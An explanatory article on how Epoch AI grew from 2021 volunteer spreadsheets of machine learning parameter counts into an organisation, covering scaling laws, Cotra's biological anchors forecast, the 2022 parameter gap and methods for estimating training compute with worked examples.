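# How Epoch AI grew out of spreadsheets of machine learning models, 2021 to 2022

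## What the spreadsheets counted and why forecasters wanted the numbers

Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on machine learning models to study how fast AI is advancing. It began in 2021 as a shared spreadsheet in which a few volunteers around Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos listed notable machine learning systems and the number of parameters in each. They later added the amount of computation used to train each system. In 2022 the group became an organisation with seven founding members and paid positions. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its founding announcement, Epoch AI said its mission was to clarify "when and how" transformative AI will come about, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

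### Parameters, operations and growth rates

A machine learning model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running the model on examples and making small changes to the parameters until its outputs improve. People usually measure a model's size by how many parameters it has.

A small neural network might guess the price of a flat from its floor area and age. These two inputs feed three neurons, which feed a single output neuron. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a number called a bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The three middle neurons have two weights and a bias each, which makes nine parameters, and the output neuron has three weights and a bias, which makes four more, for a total of thirteen.

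One guess takes nine multiplications, one per weight, and nine additions. This count leaves out the simple function that each neuron usually applies to its result. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, so a guess takes 18 FLOP. This matches the rule in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that a forward pass, one run from input to output, takes about twice as many operations as the network has connections. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Each example therefore takes about 54 FLOP. A training run that goes through a thousand flats ten times uses about 540,000 FLOP, which is the network's training compute. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

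The same arithmetic applies to large language models. Nearly all their parameters are weights, so they have about as many parameters as connections. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) calculates in the same way that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of text. A token is a word or part of a word.

A model's parameter count is still only a rough guide to its training compute. Training on ten times as many flats would take ten times the compute, with the same thirteen parameters. Architecture matters too. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, use each parameter many times, whereas the tables that turn words into numbers can hold many parameters but involve almost no arithmetic.

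Both quantities have grown so much that researchers describe them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, about seventeen orders of magnitude more than the toy network above. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year means multiplying by about 3.2 each year. Growth rates are also commonly stated as doubling times, and differences that look modest can have large effects. Over five years, a quantity grows less than sixfold if it doubles every two years, about a thousandfold if it doubles every six months, and about two hundred thousandfold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

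### Why size and compute seemed to matter

Parameter counts matter because they are related to what models can do. The evidence for this came mainly from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token.

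They found that loss fell along a power law in each of three quantities: parameters (N), training data (D) and compute (C). For parameters the relationship is

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how one divides it into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so a tenfold increase in compute, spent in the best way, cuts the loss by roughly 11 per cent. That is a small return on ten times the work. What made the result useful to forecasters was its regularity, since some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

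The shape of the network mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A model's parameter count, a single number that could be entered in a spreadsheet, therefore provided much of the information needed to predict its performance.

Each power law holds only when neither of the other two resources is a bottleneck. By the paper's estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. The curves must also flatten eventually, because loss cannot fall below zero, though Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so forecasters had to use other methods to estimate how a given loss translates into the ability to do someone's job.

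The paper also recommended that, as the compute budget C grows, model size should grow as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, so that ten times the compute would go into a model about 5.4 times larger with less than twice the data. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to the development of large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended much more data per parameter in the study known as Chinchilla. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the two teams counted parameters differently, since Kaplan's left out those that encode words and positions and Hoffmann's included them. Anyone compiling parameter counts from other people's papers faces the same ambiguity.

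### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the forecast that relied most on such numbers and released it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Her model, known as biological anchors, estimates when an AI project could first afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. It has four inputs. The compute required is the number of FLOP the training run would take with 2020 algorithms, which Cotra estimates by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Algorithmic progress lowers that requirement as researchers learn to get the same result from fewer operations. The price of computation determines how many FLOP a dollar buys, and willingness to spend determines how many dollars a developer will put into one training run. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when the compute a developer would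 pay for reaches the compute required.

In an explainer of May 2022, Epoch AI set out the values that Cotra chose:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute required | Medians from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, depending on the biological comparison | Estimates of computation in brains and in evolution; features of existing networks; scaling laws |
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit | One study of image classifiers |
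| Price of computation | Halves about every 2.5 years, levelling off after six orders of magnitude | Past trends in compute prices |
| Willingness to spend | Doubles every 2 years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP | Past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project |

History helps least with the compute required. At the low end of the range, Cotra takes the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32 and adjusts it upwards. At the high end she takes all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. She puts most weight, 65 per cent, on a family of estimates in between, for which Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the formula

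training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters. H, the effective horizon, is how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. K·P^α is a scaling law for how many stretches of that length training needs. Cotra centres F on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P on 3 × 10¹⁴.

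Existing networks inform part of this formula. Cotra gets from F to P using the number of operations current networks perform per parameter, and she bases K and α on theory and experiments on how data needs grow with model size. Both steps extrapolate a long way. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained for their 2020 paper was more than five orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's central value for P. H can't be determined from records of past systems, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, and across that range the central estimate rises from about 10³² FLOP to about 10³⁷.

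The remaining three inputs are rates of change, which past data can help estimate directly. A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on them. If the price of compute and the amount algorithms require both halve every 2.5 years while spending doubles every two, the effective compute available to a developer grows about 2.5-fold a year, ignoring the limits in the table. Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude then takes about 26 years. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient every year and the other rates stay the same, it takes a little over 13.

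Cotra's evidence was thinnest on algorithmic progress, which she wrote that she had researched very little. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020), which measured how much training later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network that had set a new standard in image recognition in 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because a narrow benchmark that many groups are trying to beat probably overstates the trend. With six more years of data, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts actual progress at about threefold a year, compared with the roughly 30 per cent a year that Cotra had assumed, and identifies this difference as the main reason her forecast now looks too late.

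In 2020 the model gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, with an 8 per cent chance before 2030. Holden Karnofsky, who was not a neutral judge because he had co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that it was the best available method for estimating such dates, but conceded that it had little history behind it. For people who accepted the framework but doubted the date, the obvious next step was to look for better measurements of the inputs.

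### What public data existed in early 2021

The best-known measurement came from *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote for OpenAI. They argued that algorithms, data and compute are the three factors that drive AI forward, and that compute is "unusually quantifiable" compared with the other two. They chose fifteen systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from 2017 that learned board games by playing against themselves. Each had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail for an estimate. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three.

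They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (some accounts give 3.5, the figure in the version of the post that AI Impacts quotes), growing more than 300,000-fold in all. Doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. Better chips explained part of the growth, but they attributed the larger part to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

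In 2019, OpenAI published an addendum by Girish Sastry and others that added ten older results to the series, starting with the perceptron, an early learning machine, in 1959. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. The estimates for these older results were accurate only to an order of magnitude, because many early papers left out details of the computers used.

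Two points on a chart of fifteen can change its message. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, recount how Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list in 2021 and concluded that growth had stalled almost as soon as the post appeared: GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. (Sevilla and colleagues' own, larger dataset later gave a doubling time between the two extremes, partly because they fitted the very largest models separately.)

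People also disagreed about what the trend would mean if it was real. OpenAI presented it as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If the advances of 2012 to 2017 took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than people had supposed, and progress could slow once budgets stopped growing at that pace. Choosing between these readings takes data on both the inputs and the results of many more systems, over a longer period.

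At the start of 2021, forecasters could find about 25 estimates of training compute in OpenAI's post and its addendum, none of them for a system newer than 2017. Their main source on algorithmic progress was one short series on the efficiency of image classifiers. The volunteers began with parameter counts because, as Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* explains, papers usually state the count or describe the model well enough for a reader to calculate it. Their first release covered 139 systems.

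## The 2021 spreadsheet of parameter counts

In the first half of 2021, Jaime Sevilla posted a public request for help with the spreadsheet. He and Pablo Villalobos had just over a hundred entries, which as far as they knew was already the largest collection of parameter counts. Sevilla did not claim that model size was an especially good measure, and he was more interested in compute and training dataset size.

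### How volunteers filled in a row

Each entry needed a reference with a link, the system's domain (language, vision, games and so on), the main task its designers had in mind, the publication date and the parameter count. The count had to come with an explanation and sources, so that others could check it. People could send entries by email or private message, or leave them as comments in the spreadsheet.

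Sevilla admitted that the rules for inclusion were still loose. He and Villalobos looked for papers with more than 1,000 citations, for systems that improved on the previous best result by more than 10 per cent on some metric, and for systems of historical relevance, which they judged subjectively. They first aimed to have one system per year in each main domain from 2000 to 2020. Volunteers would spend about an hour a week on entries, and had to be able to work out the number of parameters in a convolutional network from a description of its architecture.

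LeNet-5, a small network that Yann LeCun and three colleagues published in 1998 to read handwritten characters, shows what counting parameters involves. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. The results at each position form a new image, called a map. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, and in LeNet-5 these layers have two parameters per map, a multiplier and a bias.

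| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 6 filters × (25 weights + 1 bias) | 156 |
| First pooling | 6 maps × 2 | 12 |
| Second convolution | 6 × (3 × 25 + 1) + 9 × (4 × 25 + 1) + 1 × (6 × 25 + 1) | 1,516 |
| Second pooling | 16 maps × 2 | 32 |
| Third convolution | 120 filters × (16 × 25 + 1) | 48,120 |
| Fully connected layer | 84 neurons × (120 + 1) | 10,164 |
| Total | | 60,000 |

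The second convolution needs the most care, because LeCun's team connected six of its sixteen filters to three maps each, nine to four maps and one to all six. The volunteer also has to decide whether to count the output layer, which compares the last 84 values with ten patterns, one per digit. The team chose these patterns by hand and at first kept them fixed during training, so their 840 numbers are not trainable parameters and the total leaves them out. A common modern version of LeNet-5 connects every filter to every map, trains the output layer and has no parameters in its pooling layers, so a volunteer who worked from it would get 61,706 instead. The difference hardly matters on a chart that covers eleven orders of magnitude, but it shows why Sevilla wanted the calculation as well as the answer. The finished row would list the 1998 paper, "vision", handwritten character recognition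 and 60,000 parameters, with the calculation attached.

When the first release came out in June, its authors offered readers $5 for each mistake they found or system they added, up to a total of $600, and invited donations to raise the limit. Sevilla (2021), in *[Link post] Parameter counts in Machine Learning*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum dated 1 July, asked for more volunteers to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter the details in the spreadsheet. Sevilla recommended the work as a first project for people interested in machine learning, particularly scaling laws.

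### What the June 2021 release showed

Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the dataset on 19 June 2021, with an Alignment Forum post that Epoch AI now also hosts on its site. The dataset covered 139 systems from 1952 to 2021, 114 of them from 2000 or later. Girish Sastry, who had worked on OpenAI's addendum about older systems, had advised them at the start.

In the domains they examined, the authors found no jump in model size in 2011 and 2012, when deep learning began to displace other methods. They took this as weak evidence that the deep learning revolution continued existing trends. On this reading, neural networks had been improving steadily for years and overtook other methods around 2012. The inference is loose because a better training method can improve a model's results without adding parameters, so a smooth trend in size is compatible with a large algorithmic advance.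 The authors also warned that they had too little data to be sure the trend was smooth.

Unlike models in other domains, language models began growing much faster somewhere between 2016 and 2018. The team estimated that model size in every domain had doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until then. For the faster period, the post's summary gives a doubling time of 4 to 8 months, but an estimate "by eye" further down gives 3 to 5 months. Doubling every three months means sixteenfold growth in a year, while doubling every eight months means less than threefold growth. The team revised its estimates after correcting an error in its graphs, so the post may mix figures from before and after the correction. When the team described the result in 2022, it used 4 to 8 months.

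Some other patterns had more to do with architecture than with progress. Language systems were large even before deep learning, because statistical translation programs such as Hiero (2005) and word embeddings such as Word2Vec (2013) need more parameters as their vocabulary grows. The largest system in the dataset was a recommendation model from Facebook with 12 trillion parameters, about seventy times as many as GPT-3. Game-playing systems were smaller than vision systems, which surprised the authors because they had assumed that playing a game was more complicated.

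According to the post on Epoch AI's site, the choice of systems was biased towards academic papers, because companies publish less about commercial systems, and towards papers in English, recent work, and the three domains of vision, language and games. The authors also favoured systems they found interesting or impressive, and papers that made the parameter count easy to find. After reading hundreds of papers, they thought it quite likely that they had made mistakes.

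At least two of these choices could have exaggerated the recent growth. When a paper described several versions of a model, the team usually recorded the main one or the largest. It also tended to include models that developers had built to test how large a model could be. If such experiments became more common after 2018, part of the acceleration in the chart comes from the volunteers' choice of models.

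### What readers objected to

One reader noticed that the trend lines seemed to follow the largest recent models too closely. The researchers traced this to their plotting software, which by default fitted an exponential curve to the raw parameter counts. In that fit, an error of a billion parameters counts the same for every model, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, strongly affects the curve and a network like LeNet-5 has almost no effect. The researchers revised their estimates by fitting straight lines to the logarithms of the counts instead, so that an error of a factor of two counts the same for small and large models.

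Another reader wanted the team to delete every system that had not set a size record in its domain. Forecasters usually want to know how large the biggest model will be in a given year, whereas a line through all the points predicts the size of a typical one. Sevilla agreed that the trend in records would be useful, but pointed out that a single early outlier could distort it. For example, the team's later data includes a 2014 version of Word2Vec with around ten billion parameters, which would have kept every smaller language model off a chart of records for years. In earlier work on quantum computing, Sevilla had handled this problem by resampling the data many times and reporting the range of growth rates. He did not expect to do the same for parameter counts soon, and invited others to try.

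Some readers doubted that all parameters should count equally. A reader of the original request had already singled out Switch and GShard, two very large Google systems, as obvious outliers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a small part of the network. Most of Switch's more than a trillion parameters are unused for any given input, whereas GPT-3 uses practically all of its parameters every time. The tables that turn words into numbers are also mostly unused for any given input. The reader suggested plotting the number of operations instead, or operations per parameter. Sevilla thought the point made sense, and the June post warned that mixture-of-experts models reach high parameter counts with much less compute per parameter. After the release, another reader asked for a version of the chart without mixture-of-experts models.

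The most searching comment came from Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the release in the Alignment Newsletter. He found its graph noisy and hard to interpret. He suggested that compute could have grown smoothly throughout, and that the jump in language models might reflect where companies were running their largest experiments, which had moved from vision (2012 to 2015) to games (2015 to 2019) and then to language. Game-playing systems use few parameters for the compute they need. AlphaZero had fewer parameters than AlexNet, even though training it took almost five orders of magnitude more compute. Even with smooth growth in compute, a chart of the largest models would therefore stall while companies focused on games and rise sharply when they turned to language.

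Shah was surprised by the size of the difference. The effective horizon, the quantity H in Cotra's model, had led him to expect AlphaZero to use about a hundred times more compute per parameter than AlexNet, because a game of Go lasts a couple of hundred moves and the program learns from the result. Other readers offered two further reasons:

- AlphaZero generates its own training data by playing against itself, and runs its network about 800 times before each move. At 200 moves a game, that makes 160,000 forward passes to produce one game. AlexNet learned from photographs that already existed.
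- AlphaZero applies most of its parameters at each of the 361 points on a Go board. With a multiplication and an addition each time, that comes to 722 operations per parameter in one forward pass, compared with 10 to 15 for AlexNet.

The difference in architecture accounts for a factor of about 50, and the length of a game raises this to roughly 10,000. The repeated passes before each move more than account for the rest of the gap. LeNet-5 shows the architectural effect on a small scale. Its first layer has only 156 parameters, about 0.3 per cent of the total, but it has more than a third of the network's connections because it applies those parameters at 784 positions.

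Shah accepted that self-play changed the comparison. He suggested separating the compute used to adjust a model from the compute used to create its data, and thought that perhaps only the first had grown steadily. Checking this requires estimates of operations, which a list of parameter counts doesn't provide.

Sevilla and Villalobos already accepted the case for measuring compute, and these objections strengthened it. They had put compute on the wish list in their first request, and in the June post they named it and dataset size as the next things to add. Unlike parameter counts, operation counts put a program that plays itself at Go, a sparse model with a trillion parameters and a dense model like GPT-3 on the same scale, but they are harder to estimate. Sevilla and colleagues later presented their 2022 paper on training compute as a successor to the work on parameters.

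### The parameter gap

The team also kept adding parameter counts. In July 2022, now under the name Epoch, six of its members analysed 238 systems in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). They had by then tidied the inclusion rules, so that a system needed more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, an improvement on the best known result in a relevant benchmark, or use in an important product such as a popular search engine. Four-fifths of the systems dated from after 2010, so the team trusted the data only for roughly the last decade.

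| Systems | Number | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | about 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | about 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | about 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no clear trend | none | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in model size, measured on a logarithmic scale, that the trend line explains. The headline trend, a doubling every four months since 2018, explains less than a third of it. Splitting the recent models into two groups shows slower growth for most of them, with a doubling every eight months, and a separate cluster of very large models that appeared in 2020 and then stopped growing. The authors preferred this version, though they warned that dividing so few systems by both date and size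 risks fitting a pattern to noise.

The accompanying post by Villalobos and colleagues differs slightly from the paper. It counts 237 systems instead of 238, and it puts the growth of language models between 2018 and 2022 at four orders of magnitude instead of five. The results table, nearly the same in both, could support either figure. Going from 30 million parameters to 2 trillion is an increase of 4.8 orders of magnitude, while four years at the fitted rate of 0.9 a year gives 3.6.

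The team's work on compute had found an acceleration around 2015, about three years before the one in model size. Villalobos and colleagues thought the delay might reflect the recent turn to language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. Shah had proposed a similar explanation, but it doesn't account for the jump in compute.

The authors were most interested in a gap in model sizes. From 2020, many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few were in between. Derek Jones, a software researcher, had noticed this first. In his blog post *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (2022), he suggested that the largest models ran on purpose-built systems with more memory than rented cloud machines.

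To test whether the gap was a coincidence, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that model sizes follow an exponential trend with random scatter around it. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets with the same publication dates as the real one, and measured the widest gap in each between two groups of at least ten models. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around one in 100,000, but 10,000 simulations cannot directly measure so small a probability, so the figure is best read as "very unlikely". Nearly all the models above the gap are language models, and when the team repeated the test on language models alone, the probability rose to 2 per cent. They had also chosen what to test after seeing the gap on a chart, which further weakens the evidence.

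The way the team filled in its spreadsheet also contributed to the gap. The dataset included only the largest model from each paper, which excluded two models in this range, a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, and a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. Anthropic had published a 52-billion-parameter model, but it did not meet the inclusion criteria. The team still thought it odd that so few papers had a largest model in this range.

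They considered several explanations:

- **Purpose-built computers.** Jones's suggestion did not fit the hardware records. Developers had trained most models on both sides of the gap with chips that anyone could rent from cloud providers.
- **The cost of splitting up training.** Training needs memory for more than the parameters themselves, so a single graphics processor could handle a model of only one or two billion. A machine with 8 or 16 processors could manage about 20 billion. Beyond that, developers had to spread a model over several machines, which took extra engineering and relied on slower connections. Having paid that price, they might as well build something much larger. The authors were confident that the threshold existed, but none of the developers they wrote to had described it as a major factor.
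- **The cost of running the finished model.** One processor can run a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. But Meta had released a model with 175 billion parameters, also to widen access, that needed 16 processors to run.
- **Unequal resources.** Perhaps rich companies built the large models and everyone else the small ones. But large companies had also built many of the small ones, and this does not explain why they avoided the middle.
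- **The example of GPT-3.** When it came out, GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text in English or Chinese needed a model of similar size or a new idea, while people working on other problems could stay small.

The authors thought the evidence favoured the influence of GPT-3 as the explanation for the gap, and most of the smaller models were indeed notable for other things, such as a new algorithm or results in Arabic or Japanese. But Word2Vec had also been ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap had followed. The authors did not rule out the costs of splitting up a model, and suspected that the gap had several causes.

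The gap was already closing when the paper was written. It had first spanned a full order of magnitude, but by early 2022 new models at its edges, including Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, had narrowed it to about half an order of magnitude. The paper predicted that the gap would disappear within a couple of years, and it did. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and in May the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B. This fits the explanation based on GPT-3 reasonably well. Chinchilla had outperformed GPT-3 with well under half its parameters by training on far more text, so developers no longer needed a larger model to compete.

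## How training compute is estimated when nobody reports it

Papers seldom state how many operations it took to train a model, so the team had to work out most of the figures itself. In January 2022 Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published a guide to doing this, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which Epoch AI now hosts. It explains two methods that Amodei and Hernandez had used for *AI and compute*. One counts the operations that training requires, and the other estimates the total from the chips used and how long they ran. The guide recommends counting operations where a paper gives enough detail, and ideally using both methods as a check.

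### Counting the operations

The counting method uses the formula

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the training data. As in the flat-price example, the 2 counts a multiplication and an addition per connection, and the 3 counts a forward pass plus a backward pass at twice the cost.

The backward pass takes more operations than the forward pass because it involves two calculations at each layer. One finds how the loss would change if each weight changed, which is used to adjust the weights. The other finds how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used in the previous layer's calculations. Each takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. The first layer can skip the calculation for its inputs, since there is no earlier layer to use the result. Adjusting the weights then takes about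 two more operations per parameter. Developers usually do this once for a whole batch of examples, so it adds a negligible amount to the total, but with a batch of one it adds about as many operations as a forward pass.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla had checked this reasoning in 2021, in a study now on Epoch AI's site. They used a profiler, a program that records the operations a computer carries out. One of their test networks took in images of 150,528 numbers each and had nearly all its weights in the first layer. As they increased the batch size, its ratio of backward to forward operations approached 1:1. Another network had a single input and nearly all its weights in later layers, and its ratio fell from about 3:1 to 2:1. For deep networks with large batches, the usual case, they concluded that the ratio is close to 2:1. Even at the extremes, a multiplier of 3 overstates the total by at most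 half and understates it by at most a quarter. (The guide is not quite consistent here, since its appendices on recurrent networks and dropout still imply a multiplier of 3.5.)

For large language models the formula reduces to Kaplan and colleagues' 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's own paper gives 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations for GPT-3, but this does not independently confirm the estimate, because OpenAI used the same rule with a slightly more exact parameter count. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which depends on the length of the text. For GPT-3, which read up to 2,048 tokens at a time, including this work would add less than 3 per cent.

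Estimates for convolutional networks need more care because these networks use each weight many times for each image. LeNet-5 has 60,000 parameters but 340,908 connections, and LeCun's team trained it with 20 passes through 60,000 images. With the number of connections, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP. With the number of parameters, it gives 4.3 × 10¹¹, which is too low by a factor of nearly six.

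Operations in a convolutional layer are easy to miscount. The guide's table of common layers gives the correct formula, which multiplies the size of the filter by the number of positions where the network applies it. But a worked example further down squares the height and width of the image instead. In the example, 16 filters, each five pixels square, move two pixels at a time across an image 400 pixels square with five channels. This takes about 1.6 × 10⁸ operations, but the example gives 10¹², more than 6,000 times as many. The network is hypothetical, so no entry in the spreadsheet depends on it. But the mistaken formula also appears in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its current documentation that explains how staff fill in missing values.

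Mixture-of-experts models cause the opposite problem, because most of their connections are idle for any given token. A reader of the summary that the Epoch AI team posted on LessWrong warned that the count would be systematically too high for these models. In its current documentation, Epoch AI instructs staff to count only the active experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times as much.

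For programs that learn by playing against themselves, the formula covers the training but not the games. Training AlphaZero once on each position from a 200-move game of Go would take the equivalent of 600 forward passes, while playing the game takes 160,000. An estimate based on training examples alone would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. An estimate based on hardware depends on whether it includes the 5,000 chips DeepMind used to generate the games or only the 64 it used to train the network. The 5,000 were early Google chips that calculate with whole numbers, so strictly speaking they performed no floating-point operations. For some older models, Epoch AI records integer operations instead.

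Operation counts can also differ by a factor of two, since some authors and some software treat a multiplication followed by an addition as a single operation. The guide counts it as two, because chip makers do the same when they state a chip's speed.

### Starting from the hardware

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation rate

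The manufacturer's data sheet gives a chip's peak speed. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so the peak speed is multiplied by a utilisation rate. "Estimating Training Compute of Deep Learning Models" suggested rates of 30 per cent for large language models and 40 per cent for other networks, but acknowledged uncertainty about which rates were best.

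Their example is Image GPT, a model that OpenAI trained to predict pixels. OpenAI's blog post says that the version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, so at 30 per cent utilisation the estimate is

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which OpenAI had not reported. A chip can store each number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16, and it calculates much faster with 16. The estimate assumes 16 bits because the model was large and recent and came from a company. With 32 bits, the V100's peak is about 16 trillion operations per second, and the estimate falls to 10²¹ operations, one-eighth of the 16-bit figure. The paper suggests assuming 32 bits for work before 2019, when few people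 used the shorter format. For later work by individual researchers, it suggests assuming the software's default setting, since most of the doctoral students consulted had not tried to speed up their training runs.

Sometimes a paper doesn't even name the chip. The guide then uses the average speed of chips in other papers from the same year, based on 35 publications. For 32-bit calculations this average rises from 9.4 trillion operations per second in 2018 to 68 trillion in 2019. The estimate for a model published in January 2019 could therefore be about seven times what it would have been a month earlier.

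The best direct evidence on utilisation came from Hobbhahn, who in 2021 trained 13 image networks on a single Nvidia P100 chip. Most used between 30 and 75 per cent of its capacity. Two designs, MobileNet and EfficientNet, measured around 4 per cent or less, which he found implausible. He attributed these results to the profiler, which sometimes missed operations and in one network counted a single operation 16 times. He removed the duplicates but couldn't restore what was missing. He also had to infer whether Nvidia counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation or two. He warned that he was new to this kind of measurement and could have made mistakes.

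These results say little about large models, whose developers have to keep thousands of chips supplied with data. For those, the guide relies on reports from other people:

| Source of the figure | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Cotra's draft report, subjective estimate without much optimisation | 10% |
| Cotra's draft report, subjective estimate for large, optimised projects | 25% |
| OpenAI, assumption in *AI and compute* | 33% |
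| Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, achievable for language models on A100 chips | about 40% |
| Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, achieved for large language models | 43–52% |
| Google, achieved for its LaMDA language model | 56.5% |

The 30 per cent utilisation rate assumed for large language models is cautious. For a run as efficient as LaMDA's, it would give a little over half the true compute. The best laboratories were also improving quickly, so a fixed rate would underestimate compute more for recent models than for older ones.

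### One model by both methods

The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. It describes both the network and the hardware used to train it. The larger of the paper's two main models has 213 million parameters. Google trained it on eight P100 chips for three and a half days, in 300,000 steps of about 25,000 tokens each, or about 7.5 billion tokens in all.

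| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, as in the guide | 3.1 × 10⁸ per token × 3 × 7.5 billion tokens | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Counting, with attention corrected | 4.15 × 10⁸ per token × 3 × 7.5 billion tokens | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Six times parameters times tokens | 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hardware at 40% utilisation | 3.5 days × 8 chips × 10.6 trillion × 0.4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
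| Figure in the 2017 paper | 3.5 days × 8 chips × 9.5 trillion | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The correction concerns the attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that relate each word to the others. The guide gives each head 64 inputs, but in the 2017 paper each head receives all 1,024 numbers that represent a word and reduces them to 64. Epoch AI's documentation repeats the guide's figures and adds a parameter count based on them. The total of 210 million seems to confirm the calculation, but it leaves out about 53 million parameters in the attention heads. Counting the table of words three times offsets this omission, although the model uses one table for all three purposes.

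With the correction, the count and the hardware estimate differ by about 10 per cent. Without it, as in the guide, the hardware estimate is almost one and a half times the count. Both gaps are within the range in the guide's comparisons of the two methods on a few other models, where the estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. The figure published by the Transformer's developers is the outlier. They multiplied chip time by a speed close to the P100's maximum, as if the chips had hardly ever been idle.

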